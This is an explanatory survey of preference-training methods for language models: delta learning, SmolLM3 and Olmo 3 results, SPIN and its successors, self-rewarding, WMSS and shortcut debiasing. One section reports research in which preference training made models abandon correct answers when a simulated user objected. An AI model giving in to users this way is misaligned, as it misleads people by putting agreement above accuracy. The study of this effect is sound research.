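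The 21 pairings don't completely isolate the effect of the delta. All the models belong to one family, and the largest deltas require a very small rejected model. Part of the trend could come from mistakes that very small models make, such as ignoring the question, if those mistakes are especially useful to learn from.

The method also labels answers by model size, marking the larger model's answer as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected. For pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, GPT-4o agreed with these labels 80.5 per cent of the time. That rate is high, since Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65 per cent of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average score, 62.9 compared with 63.4, so the training seems to tolerate a fair number of wrong labels.

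### Earlier work on pairs of unequal models

Developers were ranking answers by which model wrote them before the delta learning hypothesis was proposed. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* gives the example of Intel, which made a preference dataset by choosing GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's. This avoided having to judge each pair, but GPT-4 was much stronger than the models people usually trained on such data. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) also cites a 2023 paper by Kim and colleagues as a precedent for pairing answers from models of different ability.

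Yao and colleagues came closer to the hypothesis in 2024. According to Geng and colleagues, Yao's team trained models on pairs of wrong answers, with the less wrong one marked as chosen, and this improved results on knowledge puzzles and written biographies. The method still needed a judge to decide which answer was less wrong, and GPT-4 did this best. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues argued in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) that models learn more from preference data when the two answers contrast clearly.

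### SmolLM3

SmolLM3 is an open 3-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) appeared in the same month as the paper on delta learning and describes a similar method. Geng and Lambert treat the two as independent projects that arrived at the same kind of data.

The developers found no existing preference pairs with written-out reasoning, so they made more than 250,000. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. They trained with anchored preference optimization, a more stable variant of DPO introduced by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

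In a preliminary test, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on pairs of this kind for the reasoning mode and on an existing preference dataset for direct answers. Its IFEval score was 15 to 20 points higher than after supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from a dataset for teaching instruction-following, which IFEval measures, so a large gain is less surprising than it would be on a benchmark for another skill. The chosen answers came from a model ten times the size of SmolLM3, and imitating them might also have raised the score, so this test is weak evidence of how much the rejected answers contributed.

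### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* compares training on the pairs with imitation. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning, was also trained on answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows averages over ten tests for a development version.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, source of the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, source of the rejected answers | 35.1 |
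| Olmo before this stage | 70.3 |
| Olmo after imitating the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| Olmo after preferring them to the rejected ones | 72.9 |

Training the model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its score on every test. Training it to prefer those same answers over the weaker model's helped most in mathematics and programming, and raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 58.8 to 66.3. Its IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2, so the improvement in instruction-following seen with SmolLM3 did not carry over.

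This resembles the first condition of the hypothesis because imitation did harm, but the chosen answers were not weak, since Qwen3-32B scored almost 13 points higher than Olmo. The developers suggest that Olmo had already learned from better material than Qwen3-32B's answers, so imitating them taught it nothing more. Olmo also did not surpass Qwen3-32B overall. The result supports the claim that a contrast can help where imitation fails, but does not show whether weak answers are enough.

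The developers also checked whether the model had only become more consistent at problems it could already solve. They let it attempt each AIME problem up to 32 times and counted a success if any attempt was right. The preference-trained model also did better by this measure, so it solved some problems that the earlier version missed in all 32 attempts.

Part of the advantage remained after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 70.1 to 71.9 without the preference stage, but the average reached 74.1 when the preference stage came first. These scores come from single evaluation runs, so the 2.2-point difference is approximate.

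For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, the developers compared several sources of preference data. The averages here cover nine tests.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous OLMo 2 recipe | 55.5 |
| Updated answer models, judged by GPT | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 |
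| Qwen pairs and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Using better models to write the answers didn't improve on the old data. The developers think nearly all the answers had become good, which left little contrast within each pair. Deliberately including bad answers restored the gains, which fits the finding that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of the chosen one.

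The combined data did best, but most of its lead over the Qwen pairs came from one test, BigBench-Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Six of the other eight scores changed by less than a point, while IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 rose by about 4 points each.

Larger models write longer answers, so the developers limited the difference in length within each pair to 100 tokens in the chat data. They also removed chosen answers in which a model identified itself as another developer's model. Geng and Lambert recall that models in development introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

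### When a single pair of models works badly

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from the same method. They kept the prompts from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT but replaced its answers, which many models had written and a judge had ranked, with answers from five pairs of models in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Training on the original data raised the student's average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

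They also trained six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Three of the models got worse. The other three stayed about the same or improved much less than they did with the judged data.

Curci and colleagues blame features that identify the model that wrote an answer. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as a bulleted list, in a share *p_c* of its answers, and the rejected model uses it in a share *p_r*. If the two models write independently, then guessing which answer is the chosen one from that feature alone succeeds with probability

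$$
\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|
$$

where a coin toss settles the cases in which both answers have the feature or neither does. With shares of 80 and 30 per cent, the guess is right 75 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. With many models, the one that uses more lists will sometimes write the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so the feature becomes a less reliable clue.

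The training records fit this explanation. Students distinguished chosen from rejected answers much more accurately when the data came from a single pair of models, yet their test scores improved less. Length was an obvious clue in some datasets. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82 per cent of pairs, while in the judged data the chosen answer was longer in 55 per cent. But training on the OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results, even though there was almost no difference in length, so length can't be the whole explanation.

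If single pairs leave too many clues, using more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues ranked nine models by their benchmark scores and drew each pair from different levels of the ranking. The average gain was larger than with single pairs for three of four students. For Gemma2-2B it rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, and for Mistral-7B it hardly changed. All the gains were well below those from the judged data.

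These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, in which a single Qwen pair matched judged data for both Tülu and OLMo 2. Part of the reason may be that both models in some of the new pairs, such as Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B, are far stronger than a 1-billion-parameter student. Rejecting the weaker model's answers could then teach the student to avoid writing that is better than its own. That wouldn't explain the poor results with Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected model. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one evidently doesn't guarantee a useful pair. According to *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), correct final answers don't seem to account for the gains in reasoning.

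### Giving in to the user

The Olmo 3 pairs also had an effect that the capability tests didn't measure. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. After each correct answer, a simulated user objected, for example by telling the model it was wrong and should admit it. The researchers measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 versions of the objection.

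For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate rose from 12 per cent before the preference stage to 32 per cent after it. Training on only the Qwen pairs raised it to 35 per cent, while training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half the full increase. Reversing the Qwen pairs, so that the model learned to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's answers, lowered the rate to 0.6 per cent.

Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student seems to have learned this difference along with the difference in ability. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models within three families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. Training students to imitate only the chosen answers raised the rate much less than DPO did, so most of the effect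 depends on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

The training data contains hardly any conversations of this kind. Only 4 per cent of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact. In those, the user usually asks for something the model left out, and both the chosen and rejected answers comply.

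## What can a model learn from its own earlier checkpoints?

A model can improve by contrasting itself with an earlier checkpoint, but the checkpoint has to be old enough. A copy identical to the model adds nothing, on average, to ordinary fine-tuning. Older checkpoints have given larger gains, mainly on chat, instruction-following and mathematics tests. Besides the contrast, all of these methods need reference answers or a judge to determine how the model should change.

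Checkpoints are convenient because ordinary training produces them anyway, and they share the model's vocabulary and most of its training data.

### A fresh copy adds nothing on average

Training a model against copies of itself predates modern language models. *Noise-contrastive estimation* trains a model to distinguish real data from artificial noise. The model learns little from unstructured noise, which is too easy to recognise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen, who introduced the method in 2010, suggested using a preliminary model of the data as the noise source. In *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, Goodfellow (2014) instead used a copy of the model being trained, replaced after every training step, and called this *self-contrastive estimation*.

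Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model in training gives to an example *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability from the frozen copy. The model's implied probability that *x* is real is *p* / (*p* + *q*), and training maximises

$$
V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{copy}}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\right]
$$

Immediately after copying, *p* equals *q*, so the model rates every example as equally likely to be real or fake. But a change in the model's weights θ changes only *p*, because the copy is frozen. This gives

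$$
\nabla_\theta \log(p+q) = \frac{p}{p+q}\,\nabla_\theta \log p = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_\theta \log p
$$

and therefore

$$
\nabla_\theta V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\nabla_\theta \log p] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{copy}}[\nabla_\theta \log p]
$$

The copy draws its samples with the same probabilities as the model, so the second average equals the sum of ∇*p* over all possible examples. This sum is zero because the probabilities always add to 1.

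While the model is still identical to its earlier copy, the fake samples' contributions to the gradient average to zero, though they leave some random noise in a finite batch. The remaining gradient is half the maximum-likelihood gradient that supervised fine-tuning follows, and the factor of one half only rescales the learning rate. Contrast with an earlier copy can therefore add something to fine-tuning only once the model has moved away from that copy.

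### SPIN

In self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, the weaker copy is the model's own checkpoint from the previous round. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model already trained on a set of reference answers. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts and is then trained to prefer the reference answers to its own. The improved model generates the rejected answers for the next round.

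With *y* for the reference answer, *y*′ for the model's own answer and *p_t* for the checkpoint at the start of the round, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})
$$

This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β. The same frozen checkpoint generates the rejected answers and serves as the reference model. At the first update of each round, the model and the checkpoint are identical, so Goodfellow's cancellation applies and the average update points in the same direction as in supervised fine-tuning, but the two methods diverge as the round continues.

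Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference answers. Any pair of answers is then equally likely to appear with the labels reversed. A change that lowers the loss for one labeling raises it at least as much for the other, so the loss can't fall below its starting value of 0.69. If the distributions differ, there is some λ for which a better model exists.

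The theory also gives the model that would minimise the loss exactly:

$$
p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}
$$

With λ at 1, a single round would reproduce the data distribution. The experiments mostly used 0.1, which makes the exponent 10 and causes the loss minimum to overshoot the data distribution by a wide margin. Before rescaling, an answer that the checkpoint gives twice as often as the data would become 512 times rarer than in the data. The next round would overshoot even further in the other direction. If every round reached its exact minimum, the process would converge only for λ above one half. Real training is short and uses a low learning rate, so it stops well before this minimum. The stopping theorem therefore identifies where SPIN can stop, but doesn't guarantee that it reaches that point.

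Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, using 50,000 prompts from UltraChat, a dataset the model had already been trained on. OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues, though Chen and colleagues describe the reference answers as human. The table uses a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

| Model | Average of six tests | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
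| Before SPIN | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
| One more pass of fine-tuning | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 | 57.9 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 59.9 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 | 58.5 |

The gains shrink with each round, as the theory predicts, but the researchers also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised λ to 5 for the last one, which would have slowed progress anyway. Longer training on the first round's answers never reached the second round's score, which is better evidence for repeating the process.

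In the published examples, the model learns to start with a disclaimer that it lacks current data, but it sometimes gives precise figures anyway. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the original model invents exact percentages. The reference answer begins with the disclaimer, and after one more round of training the model's answer does too. When asked about the economy of Horsham, the model from the third round gives a similar disclaimer and then quotes growth forecasts to a decimal place.

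### Keeping the first model's answers

SPIN's progress can reverse. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran SPIN for five rounds on the same Zephyr model and scored it on ten tests. The average rose from 38.6 to 41.1 by the third round, then fell to 40.6. Instruction-following continued to improve during the last two rounds, but the MMLU score fell from 57.7 to 53.6.

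They attribute the decline to the disappearing contrast between the model's answers and the reference answers. If the model's answer matches the reference answer word for word, the two terms in the loss cancel, every possible model has the same loss, and nothing stops the model from drifting. But this argument applies only to exact matches. Two different answers drawn from the same distribution don't cancel within a pair, and the loss still penalises a model that moves away from that distribution. Long answers rarely match word for word, so exact cancellation can hardly be the main cause of the decline.

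The second reported fault is easier to observe. SPIN rewards a *change* in probability since the last checkpoint, but generation depends on the probability itself. In one round, nearly half of the samples had a higher reward but a lower probability than the answer they were paired with.

Their method, T-SPIN, removes the reference model and adds *y*₀, an answer from the model as it was before the first round:

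$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\alpha\log p_\theta(y) - \alpha\log p_\theta(y')) + \beta\,\ell(\alpha\log p_\theta(y') - \alpha\log p_\theta(y_0))\big]
$$

In the first term, the reference answer is preferred and the latest checkpoint's answer is rejected. In the second, the latest checkpoint's answer is preferred and the original model's is rejected, which still provides a contrast when the first term has almost none. The second term assumes that the changes so far have been improvements, so it also reinforces any bad behavior the model has learned since the start.

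The table shows the ten-test average after each round.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| T-SPIN without the original answers | 39.8 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| T-SPIN | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

The original answers add 1.7 points by the end, and nearly half of that gain comes from IFEval. Without them, the average still doesn't fall in the later rounds, so removing the reference model may be enough to prevent the late decline.

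Plain fine-tuning is a stronger baseline here than in the first SPIN experiments. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on all 200,000 UltraChat examples and reached an average of 42.0, higher than any round of SPIN. Its GSM8K score rose from 25.9 to 42.3, whereas Chen and colleagues saw a slight drop after another pass over UltraChat. T-SPIN still had a higher average with a quarter of the reference answers, but about four-fifths of its lead came from IFEval, and its GSM8K score was lower.

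### Imitation has a ceiling

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that fixed reference answers limit SPIN. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more formally. In *adversarial imitation learning*, which researchers have used to train robots from demonstrations, one player learns a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's. The other player, the learner, tries to earn this reward. SPIN has the same structure, with one language model in both roles and the reference answers as the expert's behaviour.

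Repeated rounds of SPIN can't improve a model indefinitely, because they train it toward a fixed set of reference answers. Those answers may still be well above the model's present ability, especially if a stronger model wrote them. A more immediate problem is that some reference answers are no better than the model's own, yet SPIN still labels them as preferred. Such pairs should become more common as the model improves.

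Li and colleagues also found that SPIN's gradient magnitudes started near 10,000 and then collapsed to about 0.0001. SPIN's loss always falls a little further if the gap between reference answers and the model's own answers widens. Their alternative, SPIF, instead pushes the scaled log-ratio β log(*p*θ/*p_t*) towards a fixed positive value for reference answers and towards the matching negative value for the model's own. Its gradient magnitudes mostly stayed between 10 and 100.

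They compared it with SPIN and with SPACE, another successor, which returns to noise-contrastive estimation. The table averages their scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense after three rounds.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
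| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN ends within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning on all three models, which is unsurprising given Goodfellow's derivation. SPIF's advantage over fine-tuning is larger, at 0.7 to 1.8 points, but it shrinks on the largest model. These scores are averages over five runs.

### Rejecting answers from the past

*Self-rewarding* training avoids a fixed target by letting the model grade its own answers. The model writes several for each prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO to prefer the best to the worst. One problem is that the worst answers improve along with the best ones. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 through four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini rate the pairs. The difference in ratings between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about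 a ninth of its original size.

The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters:

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]
$$

where *r̂* is the number inside σ in the DPO loss. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, almost the same change in weights makes either one more likely. The difference in brackets is then close to zero, and training has little to work with.

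Their remedy draws on a past model for the rejected answers and on a temporary "future" model for the chosen ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces the future model, which writes seven more answers. Its best answer replaces the chosen one if the current model scores it higher.
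4. The current model trains on the improved pairs, and the future model is no longer needed.

The rejected answer comes from the original model only if that model's worst answer scores lowest of all the candidates, which becomes more likely as the current model improves.

The ablation separates the two ideas. The scores are from the last round, and all three versions used roughly the same amount of computation. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult chat requests.

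| Version | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | | 6.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 8.8 |
| With the past model | 4 | 29.1 | 25.7 | 13.4 |
| With past and future models | 2 | 29.4 | 27.9 | 14.6 |

Nearly all of the extra win rate comes from the past model. The future model mostly reduces the number of rounds needed, though it also adds about two points to the length-controlled score. This fits the earlier finding that when paired answers came from unequal models, the gap between the two answers mattered more than further improvement of the chosen one.

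The effect varies between models. Using past and future models raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 18.1 under ordinary self-rewarding to 35.9, but raised that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only from 32.9 to 33.7. Other abilities changed less. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's GSM8K score went from 55.0 to 56.3, and it solved about four more of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

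Wang and colleagues also ran SPIN from the same starting point, and its win rate never rose above 6.8. Self-rewarding can improve further because a better answer can always replace the current chosen one, but the quality of its scores depends on the judge. Both ordinary and temporal self-rewarding improved when a 13-billion-parameter external judge replaced the model's own scoring.

### Adding an old checkpoint during training

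WMSS, short for "Weak Agents Can Make Strong Agents Stronger", uses the old checkpoint's predictions instead of its answers. It is the method in *Weak-Driven Learning*, whose first author is a different Chen from the first author of SPIN. During further training, WMSS *adds* the logits of the model before fine-tuning (the weak copy) to those of the model after it:

$$
z_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, z_{\text{strong}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{weak}}
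$$

The developers apply the usual supervised fine-tuning loss to the mixture. After training, they discard the weak copy and use the strong model by itself.

Adding the weak model's logits seems to be the opposite of contrastive decoding, but removing them at the end turns the addition into a subtraction. Suppose that the weak copy is frozen and that training fits the mixture perfectly. The mixed logits then equal the target logits *z**, which describe the true distribution of the next token in the training data. Solving for the strong model gives

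$$
z_{\text{strong}} = \frac{z^{*} - (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{weak}}}{\lambda} = (1+b)\,z^{*} - b\,z_{\text{weak}}, \qquad b = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}
$$

This is O'Brien and Lewis's formula for contrastive decoding, where the target replaces the strong model and *b* sets the strength of the subtraction. At the default λ of 0.5, *b* is 1.

Suppose the right token has a probability of 90 per cent in the data and 60 per cent under the weak copy, with a single wrong token taking the rest. For the average of the two models' logits to match the data, the strong model must give the right token about 98 per cent. If the weak copy already gives it 95 per cent, the strong model must give it only 81 per cent. Used alone, the strong model would therefore overestimate the right token's probability in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

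Chen and colleagues offer a more local explanation. The loss pushes down each wrong token's logit in proportion to the token's probability. If the strong model gives a wrong token a probability of 1 per cent and the weak copy gives it 30 per cent, averaging their logits gives it about 6 per cent. The strong model receives half of the resulting push, about three times what it would receive from ordinary fine-tuning. The weak copy thus strengthens the training signal on mistakes that the strong model has almost stopped making.

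### What WMSS gained, and why the formula is only a guide

Chen and colleagues gave each method two passes over the training data. The table shows average scores on mathematics and programming tests.

| Model | Maths: fine-tuning | Maths: SPIN | Maths: WMSS | Code: fine-tuning | Code: SPIN | Code: WMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 48.5 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 56.2 |
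| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4 | 54.1 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 30.3 |

WMSS beat fine-tuning in every row and also raised scores on two tests of logical reasoning for all four models. Training Qwen3-4B took 4 hours 49 minutes with WMSS, compared with 4 hours 30 minutes for fine-tuning and almost 8 hours for SPIN. However, the main results come from single runs, and repeated measurements vary. With the default settings, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 (500 competition problems) was 71.4 in the main comparison, 73.3 in a test of different values of λ, and 68.2 in a test of the selection weights.

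WMSS also changes which examples the model trains on. It measures the entropy of both models' predictions and favours examples where the strong model is unsure or where the two differ in confidence. The strong model's uncertainty gets 80% of the weight, so this step relies only slightly on the weak copy. On three mathematics tests, selection alone raised Qwen3-4B's average from 54.4 to 56.3. Mixing the logits alone raised it to 58.2, and using both raised it to 59.9.

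The formula assumes a frozen weak copy, but WMSS's main algorithm updates both models. The weak one can therefore learn part of the correction itself, and the strong one no longer has to compensate for a fixed set of errors. Chen and colleagues also tried freezing the weak copy, which is the case the formula describes. Without the selection step, Qwen3-4B's scores were:

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K |
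|---|---|---|
| At the start of this stage | 65.8 | 85.2 |
| Both models updated | 68.8 | 86.4 |
| Weak copy frozen | 63.2 | 86.1 |

With the frozen copy, the MATH500 score fell below its starting point. So the formula explains how a contrast could enter the strong model's weights, but not why WMSS works. Other measurements also fit the formula poorly. The average entropy of the strong model's predictions rose slightly during training, from 0.44 to 0.48, although subtracting a less certain model should usually make predictions sharper. And under the formula, at λ = 0.1, the strong model's logits would have to equal ten times the target logits minus nine times the weak ones. Extrapolating that far should do serious damage, yet the average over six mathematics tests was 71.7, higher than the 67.6 at λ = 0.9, where the loss is close to ordinary fine-tuning.

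The age of the checkpoint also matters. In a separate test, the strong model came from step 218 of fine-tuning. Weak copies from step 50 and from before fine-tuning gave similar results, but one from step 200 reduced the scores to 48.4 on MATH500 and 74.2 on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful disagreement between the two models. That would explain why the scores didn't improve, but it hardly explains a loss of 17 points on MATH500, so training two similar models together may cause a separate problem.

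A comparison with DPO on MATH500 suggests that WMSS mostly made the model more consistent at finding solutions that the DPO-trained model could also find. The DPO pairs contrasted the model's own correct and incorrect solutions, checked against known answers. The WMSS model solved 75.3 per cent of problems per attempt, compared with 70.9 for the DPO model, but with 64 attempts per problem the two were almost equal, at 93.2 and 93.4 per cent. On AIME 2025, the WMSS model still led after 64 attempts, but only by one problem out of 30.

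### Early models that expose shortcuts

Researchers had earlier tried adding a flawed model during training and then removing it, to stop classifiers from relying on *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data for the wrong reason. For example, in some datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" predicts contradiction so strongly that a model can score well without comparing the sentences.

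In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first trained a model that could use only a known shortcut. They then added its log-probabilities to those of the main model during training, and tested the main model alone. Suppose the main model is undecided between two labels and the shortcut model gives "contradiction" a probability of 90 per cent. If the label is "contradiction", the combined prediction is nearly right and the main model learns little. If the label is different, the correction is nine times as strong. The main model therefore learns mostly from the examples the shortcut gets wrong. The method raised accuracy by 12 points on a visual question-answering test in which the usual answers differ from those in the training data.

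That method requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues replaced the hand-built shortcut model with a very small language model trained on the same data. They expected a model that small to learn only the easiest patterns, which would often be shortcuts. The main model did better on tests designed to make shortcuts fail, but lost some accuracy on ordinary examples.

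Other methods limit the amount of training instead of the size of the model. In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam, Cha and colleagues train two networks side by side. The loss for the first gives more weight to examples it already finds easy, so it commits to whatever it learned early. The second network gives each example the weight

$$
W(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}}(x)}{\ell_{\text{first}}(x) + \ell_{\text{second}}(x)}
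$$

where each ℓ is a network's loss on that example. If the first network has a loss of 2 and the second a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8, so the second network concentrates on cases that defeat the first.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model briefly, lists the examples it gets wrong, and trains a new model with extra copies of those examples. One test uses photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them against the expected background. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent. In a test on photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.2 to 81.1 per cent.

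All three later methods assume that a limited or early model learns the shortcut first, so its errors reveal the examples that contradict the shortcut. Nam and colleagues found support for this in simple images. When digit and colour were correlated, a network trained to recognise digits relied on colour, but a network trained to recognise colour ignored the digit, which is harder to learn. These methods would therefore miss a shortcut that is harder to learn than the real task, though such a shortcut may also do less harm.

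However, early errors can include mislabelled and unusually difficult examples as well as exceptions to the shortcut, and repeating the mislabelled ones trains the second model on wrong labels. The errors also become a poorer guide if the first model relies less on the shortcut. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a few exceptions in the first model's training data weaken this reliance, and reports better results when those exceptions are filtered out first.

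The right stopping point is also hard to find without knowing the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* chooses it using a small validation set labeled by group, such as each combination of bird and background. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) found that such labels matter most for choosing among trained models. It also found that balancing the classes or groups in the training data works about as well as more complex methods.

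Even a successful correction may leave the shortcut inside the model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained probes on the internal representations of language models that had undergone this kind of training. The more strongly the training had discouraged a shortcut, the more easily the probes could detect it.

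## What does a model learn from rejecting its answers to corrupted inputs?

A model trained to reject its answers to corrupted inputs can learn to rely more on its input, or it can learn only to recognise the corruption or avoid the wording that corruption produces. The outcome depends on what the training loss compares. Some methods compare two answers to the same image, one of which the model wrote from a corrupted copy and is trained to reject. Others keep the answer fixed and compare the clean image with a corrupted one. Comparing images has reduced hallucination more in the experiments so far, provided the corrupted image still shows part of the scene.

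### Two answers or two pictures

Let *m* be the clean picture, *m̃* the spoiled one and *x* the question. As in the DPO loss, *c*(*y* | *m*) measures how much more likely an answer has become since training started, here for a given picture. If *y* is the good answer and *ỹ* is the answer written from the spoiled picture, the two losses are

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log c(y \mid m) - \log c(\tilde y \mid m)]\big)
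$$

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pictures}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log c(y \mid m) - \log c(y \mid \tilde m)]\big)
$$

The answer loss is ordinary DPO, which Zhu and colleagues used in the book-cover experiment, and a model may be able to lower it without using the picture. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *mDPO* by training two copies of Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 10,000 existing preference pairs, one with the pictures and one without. The two copies scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions on which GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6. The rejected answers in these pairs didn't come from spoiled pictures, but the loss was the same.

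The picture loss compares the same text given the clean picture and given the damaged one, so the model can't lower it by favouring a particular wording or length. But it can lower the loss by detecting the damage. Suppose it learns to make every token of a 100-token answer 20 per cent less likely when it detects noise or a black patch, and changes nothing for clean pictures. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10, although the model is no better at interpreting clean pictures.

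### Answers written from a spoiled picture

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, an early method of this kind. POVID trains LLaVA-1.5 to prefer 17,000 answers taken from that model's earlier training data. At first, the rejected answers are versions of these in which GPT-4V has inserted plausible mistakes. Training then adds rejected answers that LLaVA produces from noisy pictures.

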